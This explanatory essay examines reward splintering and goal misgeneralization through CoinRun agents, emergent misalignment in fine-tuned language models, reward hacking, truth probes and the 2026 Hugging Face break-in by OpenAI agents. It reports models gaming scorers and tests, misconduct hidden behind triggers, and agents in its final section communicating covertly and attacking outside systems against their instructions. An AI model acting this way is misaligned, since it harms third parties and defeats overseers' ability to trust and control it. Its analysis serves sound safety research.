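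The model predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.789 with the agents' actual scores, where 1 would be a perfect match, and accounted for about two thirds of the variation in those scores. It also did better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, including one that used only the last stage of training. When they fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order effects are real but fairly small overall. This gives only limited support to the commenter who expected the order of learning to be decisive.

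Splintering offers no comparable forecast, and this one came from measuring how a particular kind of network learns. The forecast also doesn't settle the CoinRun question, because Brown and Young placed their objects at random, so going to a fixed place never worked in training and location wasn't among the features they modelled. They also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per history. Their method might work for coins and walls, but someone would have to measure how strongly a network favours each.

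### ACE: an agent with two candidate goals

Predicting the wrong goal would matter less if an agent could recognize that it had several candidate goals. As part of his research on splintering, Armstrong proposed using CoinRun to test this ability. He wanted an algorithm to generate several simple reward functions that explain the training data, including "reach the coin". He credited Rohin Shah and Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, with suggesting the problem.

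In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Gorman and their co-authors first trained a standard agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A fixed policy that cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage could easily be due to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. It largely ignored the coin, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

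The ACE agent learned its candidate goals in several steps:

1. It trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the end, and kept examples of situations that had earned a reward and situations that had not.
2. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, going mostly right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. It got no reward information from these levels.
3. The ACE algorithm compared the new images with the old examples and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right end and the other to reaching the coin.
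4. A person looked at two images, each showing a situation that one candidate scored highly, and picked the right one. This choice supplied one bit of information.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

The researchers also tested a "prudent" version, which skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates.

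| Agent | Levels in which it collected the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed rightward policy | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

*CoinRun* describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement, comparing ACE's 16.20-point lead over the fixed policy with the standard agent's 3.63-point lead. ACE collected the coin 12.57 percentage points more often than the standard agent, but still failed to collect it in more than a quarter of levels. Each agent played 50,000 levels, so luck in the choice of levels can't explain the difference. But the paper gives no results for repeated training runs, so the scores might vary from one trained agent to another.

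ACE's behaviour in individual levels supports the claim that its goal had changed. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the wall, while ACE turned round and went back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stayed on the left because it would have had to get past monsters to continue. ACE jumped straight to the coin, which ended the level before the monsters could reach it.

CoinRun is also an unusually easy case for a cautious agent. An agent unsure of its goal can go to the right end first and then return for the coin, satisfying both candidates. Under Armstrong's later measure of splintering, with weights of 0.5, the best an agent could do by pursuing each goal separately is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If nothing stops it from doing both, the best single plan for the mixture also scores 1, and the measure is the difference, 1 − 1 = 0. The reward therefore splinters under the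 original definition but barely does under the later measure, apart from the extra danger and time of the return trip. The human choice would matter more in a game where pursuing one goal ruled out the other. Even in CoinRun, the prudent agent collected far fewer coins than it would have by carrying out this plan perfectly.

The experiment also covers only one game and one kind of change to it. ACE is proprietary, and the paper gives too little detail for others to reproduce it or check how much it depended on features that suit CoinRun. Armstrong and Gorman worked at Aligned AI, the company that owns the algorithm. The standard agent's score also differs considerably from the one in Langosco and colleagues' chart. According to a footnote, the two papers used different baselines, and one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed this and considered the new scoring method reasonable. The two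 papers' percentages are still not directly comparable.

ACE's access to the new levels matters more. It had no rewards there, but it had images of coins in unusual places, and it practised on such levels before the final test. The practice was brief compared with the original 200 million steps, but the paper reports no standard agent with the same extra practice. An agent that has to act correctly the first time it meets a moved coin would have neither the images nor the practice. The experiment therefore tests how well an agent can extend a goal after exploring a new environment safely, which isn't possible in every environment. ACE's use of the images fits Armstrong's view that unlabelled examples of the new situations help show which features are worth separating.

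### Diversify and Disambiguate

Armstrong came to this experiment through splintering, but other researchers reached a similar method without it. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee, Yao and Finn, starts from underspecified data. As *CoinRun* describes it, the method trains one model with several *heads*, or output layers, that share the rest of the network. The heads learn the labelled examples and also have to make different predictions on a separate set of unlabelled ones. Someone then chooses the most appropriate head.

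The method measures difference by *mutual information*, which is how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Suppose one head answers "Did the agent reach the coin?" and another "Did it reach the right end?" On the training levels, they always agree. If both said yes half the time, knowing one answer would settle the other, and the mutual information would be 1 bit. On levels with moved coins, all four combinations of answers can occur. If they occurred equally often, knowing one answer would tell us nothing about the other, and the mutual information would be 0. Penalizing mutual information on unlabelled images of those levels therefore pushes the heads towards separate features. (A head that always gave the opposite answer wouldn't help, because its answers would still reveal the other's.)

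ACE has the same main stages. Both methods start with labelled examples that fit several rules, use unlabelled examples to find rules that give different answers, and then choose between those rules. *CoinRun* describes ACE as using unlabelled data and diversification, and reports no known earlier work that had applied such methods to reinforcement learning, so ACE is new mainly in learning rewards for an agent. The paper also mentions a method by Teney and colleagues that does not compare answers on unlabelled data, but instead penalizes models whose outputs depend on the input in similar ways.

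As with Inverse Reward Design, this overlap makes ACE weaker evidence for splintering as a theory, because researchers who started from underspecification had already designed something very similar for image classification.

### Remedies that start from goal misgeneralization

Shah and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that an agent could represent all the functions that fit its training data and defer to people when those functions disagree. They warn that requiring unanimous agreement might make the agent too cautious, while averaging the functions makes the result depend heavily on how likely each one seemed at the start. The prudent ACE agent averaged two candidate goals, which works well only if one of them is the right goal.

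Another remedy keeps the single goal but changes which levels the agent trains on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares the usual training objective, which maximizes average reward over all levels, with one that minimizes the agent's largest *regret* in any level. Regret is the best achievable reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets.

Suppose the coin is worth 1 and is away from the right end in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes right loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce this agent. But in a level where it misses the coin, its regret (the gap between its reward and the best possible reward) is 1, the maximum, however rare such levels are. Training that keeps the worst regret low would rule out this agent.

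The paper gives a general proof that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes the average, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst regret. In experiments on procedurally generated grid worlds, training on randomly chosen levels led to misgeneralized goals. Existing methods that seek out high-regret levels were more robust, but they did not always find a policy that minimizes the worst regret.

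This complements Langosco and colleagues' finding that moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly helped. Ordinary training can learn from rare levels, but nothing guarantees that it will, and searching for high regret makes better use of them. Unlike ACE, the method needs levels that distinguish the goals to be already available in training, with correct rewards. It therefore can't resolve a splintered reward unless someone has included and scored the ambiguous cases. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with any remedy based on diverse training is anticipating all the relevant variety.

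Other researchers have studied giving agents outside help. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes using feedback from a large language model. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues studied whether a CoinRun agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This is close to Armstrong's idea of letting the sorting machine call someone for help.

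This works only if the agent can detect when to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues found signs that their agent's internal state did not represent the coin. They warned that an agent may ignore whatever isn't immediately relevant to its reward, and argued that methods of asking for help need to suit the algorithm that trained the agent. The earlier analysis of a published CoinRun agent had found something like a coin detector, so agents may differ. But an agent with no feature for the coin, like the sorting machine with no concept of "on display", cannot detect the ambiguity in a level where the coin has moved, so it has no reason to ask for help.

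## Evidence from language models

Language models are harder to test than game-playing agents. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, then adjust them with examples, human ratings and automatic scores. This process leaves no record of the features or goals a model learns, so researchers have to infer them from the model's writing or its internal computations.

### Misspecified and misgeneralized goals

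The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. In *goal misspecification*, a developer or user gives the model a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. The report's example is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at producing correct answers. In goal misgeneralization, the model draws an incorrect general lesson from its training data, as with the moved coin.

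These examples are easy to classify because we know what training rewarded. Evaluators approved convincing answers, so the systems did what the feedback encouraged. This is also a Goodhart failure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same connection, warning that a capable system could amplify a small ambiguity in its instructions. We could also say that "correct" and "convincing" have splintered, but the developers would already know from the first description that their feedback needs fixing.

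The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined misgeneralization as applying an objective in unintended ways in a different environment. The 2026 definition doesn't mention a different environment, which suits language models because it is often unclear where their training environment ends. Under the 2026 definition, someone could also identify misgeneralization without first showing a distribution shift.

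More than one of these labels can apply to the same incident. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of how AI systems mislead people, lists misspecification and misgeneralization among the sources of an incentive to deceive, and distribution shift among the conditions that trigger deception. One incident could therefore involve both a wrong goal and an unfamiliar situation that brought it out. It is more useful to check each label against the incident than to look for the single correct one.

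### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task leads to misconduct elsewhere. They *fine-tuned* a language model, meaning they trained a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the typical result, in which a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code praises dictators and recommends crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on 48 preregistered questions. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misconduct largely disappeared.

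This comparison matters because the code was the same in both cases. Both "write insecure code" and "act like someone who would harm an unsuspecting user" are lessons that fit the original examples. The second lesson would also affect answers about dictators. The harmless lesson "give users what they ask for" also fits the course version.

| Label | What it would claim here | What would help decide |
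| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution shift | The model fails because the new questions are unlike its training examples | Whether fine-tuning on similar but harmless examples causes the same failures |
| Goal misgeneralization | The model keeps its skills but pursues a harmful goal that the examples were not meant to teach | Whether its misconduct is competent and consistent across tasks |
| Goodhart failure | Training pushed a measure until it stopped tracking what the developers wanted | Whether the training score keeps improving while the intended result gets worse |
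| Reward splintering | Several simple lessons fit the examples and disagree about the new questions | Whether a narrow lesson fits the examples as well as the broad one |
| Ontological crisis | The model's new concepts leave its old goal without an object | Whether the concepts it used before fine-tuning have disappeared |

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) looks for eight kinds of misconduct in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. It warns that two models with the same overall rate of misconduct may be misaligned in entirely different ways. For example, one might be hostile to people while the other gives reckless advice. The study also uses matched harmless datasets to help separate the effects of the harmful examples from those of fine-tuning in general.

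The persona study gives evidence about the last row of the table. It examined a model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes while processing text, and found a small set of directions in them that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data had in common. The directions were present before fine-tuning and seemed to correspond to a persona, or character. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the activations of a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases, and the rate rose with the amount added.

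The first result alone could mean that removing the directions interfered with learning in general. The second makes this less likely, because the directions also caused misconduct without any fine-tuning. Together, the results are evidence against an ontological crisis, because the model apparently used a concept it already had. They also fit poorly with splintering in the sense of a move to a new world-model, although the training examples could still have been consistent with both a narrow lesson and a broad one.

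Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for signs of that ambiguity. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to find a model that fit the training data at least as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples. This negative result is useful because D'Amour and colleagues had found many differences between equally accurate image classifiers. However, it covers only one task, and it shows which solutions training finds, while splintering depends on which solutions fit the examples. A narrow solution may exist even if these schedules don't reach it.

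Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations on the test questions, measured before fine-tuning, could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Brown and Young's predictions about game-playing agents also came from measuring the network.

In CoinRun, one can score the new behaviour with the training objective, but here the fine-tuning objective can score only some of it. Insecure code scores well on a coding question because it resembles the examples, while praise for dictators gets no score because the examples contain no correct answer to a question about dictators. The insecure code is therefore what the data specified, and the praise is a generalization from it. Calling that generalization *goal* misgeneralization also requires evidence that the model is pursuing something, and a consistent persona is weaker evidence of that than an agent repeatedly reaching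 the wrong place.

### Reward hacking and the wording of instructions

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in an unintended way. For example, a programming model might write code that passes the tests it has access to but fails on other inputs. The developers intended the tests to measure whether the code works, so this is a Goodhart failure, which they could confirm by running the code on new inputs.

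Reward hacking can also lead to other misconduct. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites two studies of this: *School of Reward Hacks*, in which models learned to hack harmless tasks, and *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The hacking and the later misconduct may need different labels. If a model learns to cheat on programming tests and then lies about something unrelated, the cheating earned a reward in training but the lie may not have, so the developers would need to check the two separately. If similar lies also earned rewards, the whole pattern could be misspecification.

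*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the wording of training instructions affects what a model learns. The researchers added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the fine-tuning instructions, such as a request for code that worked only on the supplied test cases. The training examples still contained this hack, but the added request prevented the model from learning it as its usual behaviour, without substantially disrupting its learning of the intended skills.

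This resembles the security course. The examples suggest that hacking is a good response to an ordinary programming task, unless they include the request, in which case "do what the user asked" explains them equally well. Splintering explains this change well, because the request adds a feature that separates the two lessons. When the user later asks for ordinary working code, a model that learned to follow requests should provide it.

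Splintering does not explain why some requests work better than others. Wichers and colleagues found that requests that elicited the unwanted behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning protected the model better. One plausible reason is that a model that already hacks when asked needs to change less to match the examples. This explanation is about how training works, and researchers could test it by measuring how much a model changes under different requests.

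The protection may also be less complete than it seems. *Conditional misalignment* argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. A model trained with a request to misbehave may do well on standard tests but misbehave when different instructions precede the conversation. The reworded data fits both "hack when the user asks" and "hack in contexts that resemble the training instructions". Testers have to vary the context as well as the questions to find out which lesson the model learned.

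Wichers and colleagues studied whether a model learned the behaviour named in the request, not whether reward hacking spread to other misconduct. They found that the wording of the request can change what a model learns from similar outputs, but they did not show that rewording would prevent every kind of spread.

### Does a concept keep its meaning?

The most literal test of splintering is to look for a concept inside a model and check whether it means the same thing in new situations. Researchers often use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes how to build one for truth. The model processes statements that people have labelled true or false, and the probe learns to predict the labels from the model's activations. The probe can then classify statements it was not trained on.

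A linear probe gives each activation vector h the score

θ·h + b,

where θ is a direction and b is a constant. With suitable labels, a positive score means "true" and a negative one "false". If the direction represents truth, it should still separate true statements from false ones when the subject or wording changes.

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to detect whether statements about several subjects were true, and found that the probes also worked on a subject outside the training data. But Levinstein and Herrmann later found that similar probes lost about 20% of their accuracy when the statements included negations. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Marks and Tegmark interpreted such failures as a sign that the probes might detect features that merely correlate with truth in the training data.

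*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) evaluates probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on simple statements were nearly perfect from the model's fourth layer onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that detected whether the words in a statement usually belong together could fail this way, because "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together whether or not the sentence contains "not". In the middle layers, the probes handled negation well.

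Probes have also had mixed results under other changes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the style of medical language left the truth direction largely intact, but negation and a change of dataset caused real failures. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language proficiency performed 37.9% worse on new data. They tended to pick up the language and topic of a text instead of the writer's proficiency.

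In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Probes trained on any of three datasets of factual questions also worked on the other two, but those for biology and mathematics mostly didn't transfer. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which means they were more than 60 degrees apart. Azizian and colleagues call such pairs nearly orthogonal, but that overstates the separation for pairs close to 60 degrees.

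More similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59, but similarity accounted for only 35% of the variation. Training a probe on six datasets didn't make it work well on the seventh. A probe trained on all seven performed nearly as well as the specialized probes, so variety helped with tasks included in the training data.

A change of task might lead a model to use a different feature, in which case the old one has not necessarily changed its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, came closer to a direct test by asking the same questions before and after a conversation. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model each yes-or-no question with both possible answers and trained a probe to distinguish the factual answers. To measure the result, they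 added up the following difference over all the questions:

score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer.

If the factual answer scores 3 and the other scores −1, the question adds 4 to the total. If they later score −2 and 1, the question adds −3 because the probe now ranks the factual answer below the other.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse its real answers. After a few examples, the factuality direction reversed, as did a similar direction for ethics. They suspected that the probe was detecting the answer expected of the model, which normally matches the factual one. They trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that expected answers alone could no longer explain the labels.

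The new probe still reversed on some questions during two replayed conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it talked about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The table shows how often the model answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
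| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The probe similarly continued to separate factual from non-factual answers to general questions but reversed them for questions related to the conversation. The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result, because the right answer to a question about a model's consciousness is debatable. In a scripted argument between two models, the direction flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. It changed much less after science-fiction stories.

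This is a good example of a splintered feature. Three possible meanings of the feature, "factual", "expected in this conversation" and "factual according to the role being played", agree on ordinary questions. The opposite-day examples rule out the second meaning, and the later conversations separate the other two. The procedure is like adding CoinRun levels with moved coins and then discovering that the agent had relied on yet another proxy.

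However, the feature that splintered was the researchers' label for a direction in the model's activations. The model's parameters stayed the same, and it may still have represented the facts elsewhere in its activations. Lampinen and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model is playing a role, and they don't claim that its underlying knowledge changed. They tested only a few conversations and did not establish that this direction caused the answers.

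The concept of splintering correctly directs researchers to situations in which the candidate meanings disagree, but they could not have used it to predict that the direction would change less in the 12B model and hardly at all in the 4B one. If developers used the probe as a lie detector, it could label false answers as true in the conversations where they needed it. If they also rewarded a model for a high factuality score, they would risk a Goodhart failure.

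### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part, after finding an unauthorized way to communicate.

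The instructions required agents to solve each task by one specified route and warned that other approaches would fail. The benchmark's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved that way, which they had not intended. METR found that agents given these tasks often looked for ways to get a passing score anyway.

METR used AI analysts to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The analysts identified interest in the scorer as a motive for 97 agents, interest in task solutions or records of other attempts for 89, and helping other agents for only 21. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents.

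These figures are uncertain. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and its analysts used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR noticed that this model often adopted the perspective of the agent whose record it was reading. Even an accurate summary of an agent's written reasoning might leave out some of what influenced its actions.

Goodhart's law is an obvious way to describe the agents' behaviour, since they pursued a score that was supposed to measure cybersecurity skill. But some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to get information that might help others pass, which a goal of maximizing their own scores does not explain well. They may have pursued success for the group, or treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not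 investigate whether that explained their behaviour.

It also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so several labels could apply. If training rewarded passing scores however the agents obtained them, the developers misspecified the goal. If training rewarded only legitimate solutions, but the agents learned to value a passing score for its own sake, the goal misgeneralized. An agent could write the same reasoning in either case.

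Distribution shift could have contributed if impossible tasks or contact with other agents were rare in training. However, METR reports that OpenAI has described agents using unauthorized message boards in training since May. Such contact was therefore not entirely new, though its scale may have been. Investigators would need to compare the training tasks with the July tests to assess the shift.

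Splintering is also a plausible explanation. On solvable tasks with a reliable scorer, "solve the task as instructed" and "get a passing score" lead to the same result. On an impossible task they lead to different results, as the two goals in CoinRun did when the coin was moved. METR's account doesn't suggest an ontological crisis, because the agents still had concepts for the task, the scorer and the permitted route.

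Armstrong's remedy might not have helped here. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, and METR saw no case in which an agent concluded that it was intended, so an agent that asks for guidance only when its instructions seem ambiguous might not have asked. Training could still have left the agents' goals ambiguous, but by July many of them could tell what the instructions allowed and continued anyway.

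According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations of such incidents to determine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. The first answer could help distinguish misspecification from misgeneralization. If similar shortcuts had earned rewards, OpenAI would need to correct the scoring. Otherwise, correcting the scoring would not address the cause, and OpenAI would need to find out which other goals were compatible with its training tasks.
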